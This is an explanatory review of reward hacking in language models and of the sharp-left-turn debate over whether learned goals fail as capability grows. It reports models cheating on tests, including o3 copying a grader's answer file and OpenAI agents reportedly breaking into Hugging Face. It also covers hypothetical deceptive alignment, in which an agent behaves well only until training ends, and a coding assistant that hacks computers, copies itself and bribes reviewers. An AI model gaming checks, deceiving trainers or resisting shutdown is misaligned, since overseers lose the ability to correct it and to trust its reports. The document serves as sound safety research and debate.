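Researchers often measure a language model's rate of reward hacking, usually defined as the share of attempts in which the model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable and training optimizes an imperfect reward more strongly. Recent measurements support this fairly well for reinforcement learning, but the evidence on model size is mixed.

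*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The tests covered eight settings in which a model could cheat. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The model cheated if it made up an answer that passed the format check.

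The second model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% across the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the difference may reflect skill, because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that on multi-step tasks that require tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited a flaw in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the developer trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This 23-fold difference is much larger than the 56% increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured between V3 and a related model, R1. The size of the effect evidently depends on the tasks and the models compared. V3 and R1-Zero also differ in the rest of their later training, so the comparison doesn't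 isolate reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences between models.

Capability alone can't explain Thaman's results. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed similar shares of the tasks (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero. On harder versions of the tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, the rates rose to 19.6% for o3 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

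*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found a similar mixture with coding tests that no honest solution can pass. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated in 54.0% of cases on one set of tasks. But newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reward hacking does not generally increase with model size. The researchers trained four sizes of one model to answer questions about images, some of which it should refuse to answer. One reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model then judged which responses were hacks. The share of hacks fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

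Size may have given no advantage here partly because even the smallest model can refuse a question. That can't be the whole explanation, since stopping a car on a ramp is also easy and only the larger networks learned to do it.

The falling rate also didn't make the reward safe. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were still worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. This share was 26.4% with a reward that also compared the answer with a reference answer.

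Gao and colleagues had already found that policy size had little effect in their smaller comparison. With policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. An experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) suggests that capability can affect how quickly hacking appears rather than how common it eventually becomes. Models that reason before answering exploited a deliberately flawed reward sooner than models that don't, but both kinds ended up doing so at close to the maximum rate.

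The training reward was at fault in the image experiment and in the one with the deliberately flawed reward. For the models tested by Thaman and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the evidence doesn't show whether it was. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise in cheating on coding tasks. The models may have earned reward for cheating in training, which would be reward misspecification, or they may have generalized to cheating from honest work in training, which would be closer to goal misgeneralization. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, but the two need different remedies.

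### A label that changes the behaviour

Training or size made all these models more or less likely to exploit a score. A language model can also behave well or badly depending on a cue in the prompt. To study this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, which were identical under both labels.

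Barzdukas and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,500 example responses, half from each of two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to respond as each of them about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model almost always responded as Alice.

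| Accuracy | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 0 |

Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

To explain the result, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies and assume that training changes only their weights. If policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average training reward rᵢ, the average reward of the mixture is r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, which gradient ascent changes at the rate

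wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of one half. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. How either would behave under label B doesn't affect these rates. In the limit, only the policies with the highest training reward keep any weight.

The shift is exogenous for someone who trains the model under label A and then uses it under label B. But the table also shows that the new label did not harm the original model, whose accuracy stays at 0.40 when only the label changes. Changing only the policy raises accuracy by 0.23. Changing both lowers it by 0.40, which implies an interaction of −0.63. The earlier case of the locked door also involved an interaction.

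The reinforcement learning reward correctly scored every question it covered. The flaw came from the example responses, which trained the model to refuse under one label or the other. Reinforcement learning then selected Alice without testing what she did under label B. It is less clear whether the model learned a wrong goal, since refusing a question requires no skill. A variant of the experiment gives better evidence of a competent failure. Instead of refusing, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, which they could do reliably only if they knew the right answer. Training on one label again lowered accuracy on the other.

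Another experiment used the years 2024 to 2027 as labels. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model from three policies, each of which answers questions up to a certain year and refuses later ones. At first, the policy that stops after 2024 was the most common, at 78%. After training on 2025 questions, the policy that stops after 2025 reached 81%, and after further training on 2026 questions, the policy that stops after 2026 reached 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout. The model improved only on the years its training had reached, unlike the tree-chopping agent, which eventually corrected itself through continued learning.

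The zero for 2027 was built into the design, because none of the three policies answers questions from that year. The model's movement forward one year at a time is more informative. The policies that stop after 2025 and after 2026 both answer 2025 questions, so training on that year rewards them equally. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. The policy that stops after 2025 supplied 15% of the original examples, compared with 5% for the one that stops after 2026, so it prevailed. The maze theorems left open which of several equally rewarded policies training would produce, and here the starting weights determine the result.

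Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and characters are artificial, and the experiments don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary models. But real prompts contain similar cues. The researchers cite evidence that advanced models can often distinguish tests from real use, and they suggest that developers might include less information about dates in training prompts.

### Capability added after training

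A model can become more capable after its training ends if a developer gives it access to files and programs, lets it run for longer, or has it write many answers and keeps the best. These changes leave the model's weights fixed. If the model then exploits a flaw it couldn't reach before, no training reward corrects that behavior, and its next run will start from the same policy unless someone retrains it.

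A new tool counts as greater capability if one treats it as part of the agent, and as a changed environment otherwise. Either way, the model can reach situations that it couldn't reach in training.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case, because it requires only more computation and a reward model to choose among the answers. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 4 for 148 answers and 10 for 60,000. Suppose the true reward peaks at 148 answers. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a developer who samples 60,000 instead would keep only about two thirds of the peak gain, although the proxy score would be higher than ever. The fault lies in the reward model that picks the answers, since the language model itself hasn't changed.

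How much searching a reward model can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

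σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4, so the gain can't exceed about 3.6σ, however long the search continues. Best-of-n sampling reaches a divergence of about 6.4 at about 1,600 answers. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.2σ.

In tests by Aouad and colleagues with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the square-root-of-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theorem assumes that the starting policy has no information about which answers people prefer. A real language model usually has some, so the ceiling is more useful as a guide to how slowly returns grow than as an exact limit.

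More reasoning before an answer has a weaker effect on cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave six models a low or high reasoning budget, and all six cheated more overall on the high setting. But the difference was within the margin of error for three models, and every model cheated less in at least one environment when it reasoned more. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as on any other setting.

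Longer runs give a model more opportunities to cheat. Thaman linked up to seven tasks into a chain, with later tasks depending on the results of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately for chains of three and four, and jumped at five. A change in grading may explain the jump better than length does. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against criteria hidden from the model, so the model could no longer confirm that its own work was correct.

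*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games. Models that kept their memory between games tended to continue cheating once they had started. This resembles learning, but it comes from the stored record of earlier games rather than from a reward that changes the weights. Clearing the memory might stop the cheating, but the model could still discover the same exploit again.

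Tools can expose a tendency that a test without tools would miss. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers meant only for the grader, and copied the answers. A model that couldn't open files could not have done this. When Thaman restricted file access and strengthened the checks, the average exploit rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. These measures remove opportunities to cheat without changing the policy, so a new tool or an overlooked file could bring the behaviour back.

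The experiments on longer runs, memory and tools again don't show whether the problem came from the training reward or the learned goal, because they record what finished models do but not how the original training would have scored that behavior.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

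The scoring rule can greatly change the estimate of a model's horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, completes 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated attempts count as failures, 57% if the evaluator excludes them and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the model often cheats on long tasks, the same happens across a wide range of task lengths, and the horizon estimates differ widely.

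The test score is a proxy for doing the task. On short tasks, the score may closely match how well the model does the task, because honest work is often the easiest way to pass. On longer tasks, a model that cheats can pass without doing the work, so a rising score no longer shows that it can do more. Counting cheated attempts as passes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them all as failures may understate its capability, since it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

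These estimates don't show why the model cheated. Its training may have rewarded passing a check by any means, or the model may have learned to do this even though the reward was accurate. Finding out would require scoring the cheated attempts with the original training reward, which usually only the developer can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack alone doesn't show whether the cause was a flawed training reward or a wrongly learned goal.

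## Human evolution and the argument that goals fail when capabilities jump

Experiments on current models can't show what a much larger gain in capability would do to a learned goal. Researchers who argue about this often turn to history instead, particularly the evolution of human intelligence.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that pass on more copies of their genes, through their own offspring or through relatives who share those genes. Hardly anyone tries to maximize this fitness. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, remarks that if people explicitly wanted it, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. People want food, comfort, company and sex, and for most of human history, pursuing these usually went along with leaving descendants. Then people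 learned to make reliable contraceptives, and many chose sex without children.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why evolution would produce proxy goals. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids the injury without that reasoning. Early humans also couldn't discover DNA through their senses, so a brain that valued copies of its genes would have needed an inborn model of what genes are. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate their concepts and, to some extent, to prove that mismatches between a proxy and the intended goal can exist, but they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

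Some writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, doubt that the mismatch is large. As Byrnes summarizes their case, humans have not gone extinct, most people still want children, and our descendants may one day spread through the universe. However, women in most countries now average fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population stable.

Whether humans have failed at evolution's goal also depends on how that goal is defined. If medicine someday replaced DNA with a sturdier molecule, that could count as a great success for genetic fitness or a complete failure. Byrnes points out that either definition would have led to the same early humans. Designers of AI systems, unlike evolution, have intentions, so such a question has an answer for them, but their training data may also fit both definitions.

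### A shift that people made and each person inherits

Humans invented contraceptives, ice cream and video games, while the laws of physics and chemistry stayed the same. If we treat humanity as a single agent, it reached new states by becoming more capable, so the shift was policy-induced. Byrnes similarly argues that other species usually start to behave maladaptively because the climate cools or a rival arrives, whereas humans created their own new conditions, and did so far faster than any other species.

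For an individual, the shift looks exogenous, because someone born in 1990 did nothing to bring contraceptives about. Someone living 100,000 years ago might have used them in much the same way if a visitor had handed them out, without becoming any more capable. The visitor could have shown early on that humans were pursuing a proxy, just as a tester could have shown this about the shield-collecting agent by starting it in a grid without monsters.

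The same could be true of AI systems that build on each other's work. Each new system would use tools and face conditions that earlier systems had created, so testing one system in today's environment would not show what the whole series might cause.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the idea that humans were trained in one environment and then moved to another. Each person's brain learns throughout life from its own reward signals and prediction errors. Ancestral and modern people are therefore products of separate training runs, and their different behaviour is unsurprising.

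This seems right about the policy, but the inborn reward signals carried over to the new environment. Sweet tastes are still rewarding, although sugar is no longer scarce. The case then resembles Fu and colleagues' maze, where new agents went the wrong way because they were trained on a reward inferred before the wall moved. On this reading, the inborn drives are a misspecified training reward, and human evolution is weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization.

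### Objectives that match only in training

Hubinger and colleagues describe how a trained network could come to have an objective of its own. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer. The learning algorithm that trains a network is one, which they call the base optimizer. If the network also searches, it is a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". Each has its own objective:

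- training chooses the network's parameters θ to maximize the base objective of the resulting policy π;
- the network chooses π to maximize the mesa-objective that θ encodes.

Training sees only the policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour in training will do.

A small model suggests when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose training has P bits to spend on shaping the network, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. A built-in search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to create. The total available in each situation is

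(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and a 10-bit search procedure uses 500 of it, the total is 1,000/N without search and 500/N + 10 with it. Search gives the higher total when N, the number of kinds of situation, is above 50. Varied training, which helped agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze learn the right goal, may therefore also favour networks that plan towards a goal of their own. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

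Training may not produce the right goal even when the environment contains enough information to identify it. In a variant of the button-and-lamp example, the lamp lights ten seconds after the button press, and the reward comes with the light. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward is for the light. But an agent that values button presses behaves the same way as one that values light, so training that selects only on behaviour can't favour one over the other.

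Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across possible future data. One example is a cleaning robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor well until it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source. Another robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it picks up. It cleans only because of this mistake, and it will stop once it understands the world better. A third agent at first knows only a simple strategy, which happens to suit its designers. After running long enough, it thinks of a more complicated strategy that doesn't suit them.

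A visitor could expose the first robot's goal by bringing a potted plant into the room. The other two agents' goals could be exposed in the same surroundings if the agents had better knowledge or more time to think.

### The sharp left turn, step by step

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) gives a four-step argument that highly capable systems fail this way by default.

1. At some point a system will generalize far enough beyond its training to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It won't need training in each skill, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
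2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and acting effectively. Capabilities therefore form something like an "attractor well", into which different systems slide from different starting points.
3. The well leaves one thing open, which is what the system optimizes for. No comparably strong force pulls that towards the designers' goal.
4. A system that has become this capable has reasons to work around its restraints, because being shut down or limited would get in the way of almost any goal.

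Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI system in many games and simulations. The system follows objectives written in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities generalize far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its training against believing that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it makes the system's beliefs more accurate, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

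The argument depends heavily on its third step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, says reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and fails elsewhere. However, correct feedback can penalise a wrong goal if the agent meets situations that expose it. The tree-chopping agent, for example, lost almost all its reward and changed its behaviour. The third step is therefore strongest where training contains no such situations, where people score them wrongly, or where the first such situation does permanent damage. Soares would expect all of these problems with a system that can do things its designers never imagined.

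Soares combines two separate claims, that capabilities generalize further than goals and that capabilities increase suddenly. A sudden increase would do no harm if the goal carried over, and a goal could fail to carry over even if progress were slow. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of his post, adds that the term refers to specific dynamics that might produce generally capable systems, not merely to the observation that capabilities have generalized more than alignment.

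An abrupt failure also does not imply an abrupt gain in skill. In the two-room example, the agent abandons the coin once its error rate falls below about 16%, however gradually it improves. But the speed of improvement affects how skilled the agent is when it first fails. If the error rate falls from 20% by one point a month, the agent abandons the coin after about four months, and the designer can correct it while it is only slightly more skilled than before. If the error rate falls from 20% to 2% overnight, the agent is far more capable by the time it first fails.

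Soares doesn't claim that a system must rewrite itself to make this jump. He notes that humans far outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains.

### Deception without a new environment or new skill

A learned goal can lead to sudden bad behaviour when the environment changes, when the agent becomes more capable, or when an agent that had been behaving well to avoid correction stops doing so.

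Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant whose proxy goal stops matching the intended goal when its environment changes. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but it keeps pressing her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Although it lies to her, it had no hidden plan in training. It was booking restaurants then too, and she was happy with them. For the robot that believed it was destroying dirt, the two goals stop matching when the robot becomes more capable and learns that its belief was false.

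Hubinger and colleagues call the third route deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid five times. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training covers only the first two runs, and changes the agent's objective if it goes to B in either. Going to B during training would therefore get the agent to B only once, because it would go to A in every later run, whereas going to A twice lets it go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this will go to A, as its designers want, until training ends.

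The example requires three things of the agent:

- its objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters;
- it knows that it is under selection, and roughly for what;
- it expects the threat of modification to end.

The agent is no more skilled in the fifth run than in the first, and the grid is the same. Deception doesn't even require the agent's situation to change, as one could say it does when training ends. Suppose the agent can't tell training from deployment and will make 1,000 runs after training. If it goes to B at random in a third of its runs, it has a 4/9 chance of getting through both training runs unmodified. It would then reach B about 333 times, so its average across both outcomes is about 148 visits. Going to B every time would give it only one visit. With 100 training runs, the one-third policy would almost certainly fail, but an agent that went to B in 1% of its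 runs would still average nearly four visits.

These routes need different remedies. Training on examples from a pandemic would probably fix the scheduler, but more varied training might only teach a deceptive agent more about what its trainers want. Hubinger and colleagues argue that once the agent cooperates fully with training, its own objective has little effect on its behaviour, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. The minimax regret guarantee in the cheese maze wouldn't help either if the agent could recognize deployment by a cue absent from every training level.

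A deceptive model must represent the fact that its designers would disapprove. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for that knowledge inside the network or using other models to draw it out, but warn that a model might learn to fool these methods too.

### A coding assistant that seeks merged pull requests

Shah and colleagues also tell a longer story in which greater understanding leads to concealment. A company trains an AI assistant to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Programmers judge which of two requests better implements the feature. The company trains a reward model on these judgements, then uses it to improve the assistant through reinforcement learning. Good requests are merged into the program. The assistant also has internet access so it can look up programming advice.

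The assistant becomes very good at its job, but it has learned to pursue a proxy, getting people to click the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code. As it reads more, it learns that it is a neural network and that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It then thinks of a better way to get its code merged. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge whatever it submits.

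The proxy becomes harmful when the assistant understands enough for this plan to get more merges, on average, than honest work. Suppose it expects to submit 1,000 more requests. Honest work would get 900 of them merged. The criminal plan would get all 1,000 merged if it succeeded and none if the researchers caught the assistant, so the plan is better only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the chance is 60%, an assistant that cares only about merges still writes useful code, and its overseers see nothing wrong.

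The task, the button and the reviewers are the same above and below that threshold, so the shift is policy-induced. Better monitoring could keep the proxy harmless by keeping the chance of success below 90%, but each gain in the assistant's skill would raise that chance again.

Retraining might not repair the damage. The original feedback was correct because the original reviewers would have scored a worthless request poorly. Reviewers who have taken bribes may not do so, and a reward model trained on their judgements would then favour the assistant's plan, so a wrongly learned goal could lead to a wrong reward.

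Shah and colleagues call the story speculative and don't expect events to follow it, although they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the hacking in the story easier to believe, but it is not evidence that a model would spend months doing good work while it waited for a chance.

### Is evolution evidence about trained networks?

Pope's main objection concerns the speed of the human jump. Evolution changes genes slightly each generation, while a brain learns all the time. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans can pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological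 evolution.

On this account, human abilities took off because culture let people pass on what they learned, when nearly all of it had previously been lost. AI training has no similar loss to fix, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than dividing it among millions of small ones that they soon delete. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave room for experiments along the way.

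Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope goes too far when he concludes that nobody should cite evolution at all. Understanding the mechanism behind a past event doesn't usually make the event worthless as a comparison, and if it did, few historical comparisons would be useful. A commenter on Pope's essay argues that opening the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, because human abilities jumped again after farming began, long after culture had started to accumulate.

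Pope's argument seems strong against anyone who uses human history to predict how sudden the jump in AI capabilities will be. It is weaker against Hubinger and colleagues, who need only one case of an optimizer producing another optimizer with a different objective.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, and offers another comparison. He imagines a minor goddess, Ev, who designed human drives 100,000 years ago to promote genetic fitness, tested them in Africa and returns today. She finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes indoors. Ev stands for AI programmers, who may choose a system's rewards sensibly and still fail to foresee what it will value after it invents new options for itself.

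According to Byrnes, that kind of open-ended invention requires people to pick out good ideas and build on them, as well as pass ideas on, which is the part Pope emphasizes. In 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not yet do all of this to any significant degree, because they could not permanently revise what they knew after rejecting a bad idea. He expected later systems to manage it, probably over a longer period than a single training run. He therefore accepts that goals may fail to keep up with capabilities but doubts the most sudden version of the jump.

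Ev was also away for 100,000 years, whereas human developers can supervise their systems much more closely. Beren Millidge and Pope even argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because knowing what one wants is easier than achieving it. For example, a person can object to a plague without knowing how to engineer one. Byrnes replies that this helps if the system's wish to be helpful is robust, but that this wish may not survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options. People also have to recognize where a plan leads before they can object to it, and Friedl and colleagues' weather example, in which developers could not check answers about sunshine, suggests that they sometimes won't.

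Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith's approach to safety relies on controlling AI systems' options as well as their motivations. If a system has few enough options, it might never reach the states where its imperfect goal leads to harm. Soares's argument implies that limiting a system's options gets harder as systems get better at finding ones nobody has thought of.

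### What each side predicts

| | Soares | Pope |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden gain in many abilities at once | Expects one, without training for each new skill | Sees no reason to expect one unless training data expand to match |
| Existing alignment methods after a jump in capability | Fail by default | Mostly keep working after ordinary adjustments |
| Good behaviour in weaker systems | Little evidence about stronger ones | Useful evidence about stronger ones |

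Byrnes's view also predicts that two equally capable systems could turn out differently if one develops its own ideas for years and the other checks each new step with people.

Pope proposes testing his position by choosing an alignment method and a technique for improving capabilities at random, combining them, and checking whether the alignment method becomes less effective. He lists eight alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven capability advances, such as better rules for how much data to use with a model of a given size. He expects no pair to interfere catastrophically. He is less confident about systems that refine their own training data, since data affect a model's values more than its architecture does.

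A serious failure in these tests would be evidence against Pope's view, but a long run of successes would be little evidence against Soares's, because he also expects alignment methods to look good before the jump. He has already said that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He might be reassured by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. But he doesn't specify those levels and says only that he hopes to recognize them when he sees them. The mixed results on cheating in current models are consistent with either view.

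A more informative test would take a system that has become skilled in a field its training barely covered and check whether the restraints it learned elsewhere still hold there. Soares's argument implies that they should fail once the system is capable enough, while Pope would expect them mostly to hold. The result would not settle much unless the two sides agreed beforehand on the level of capability required.
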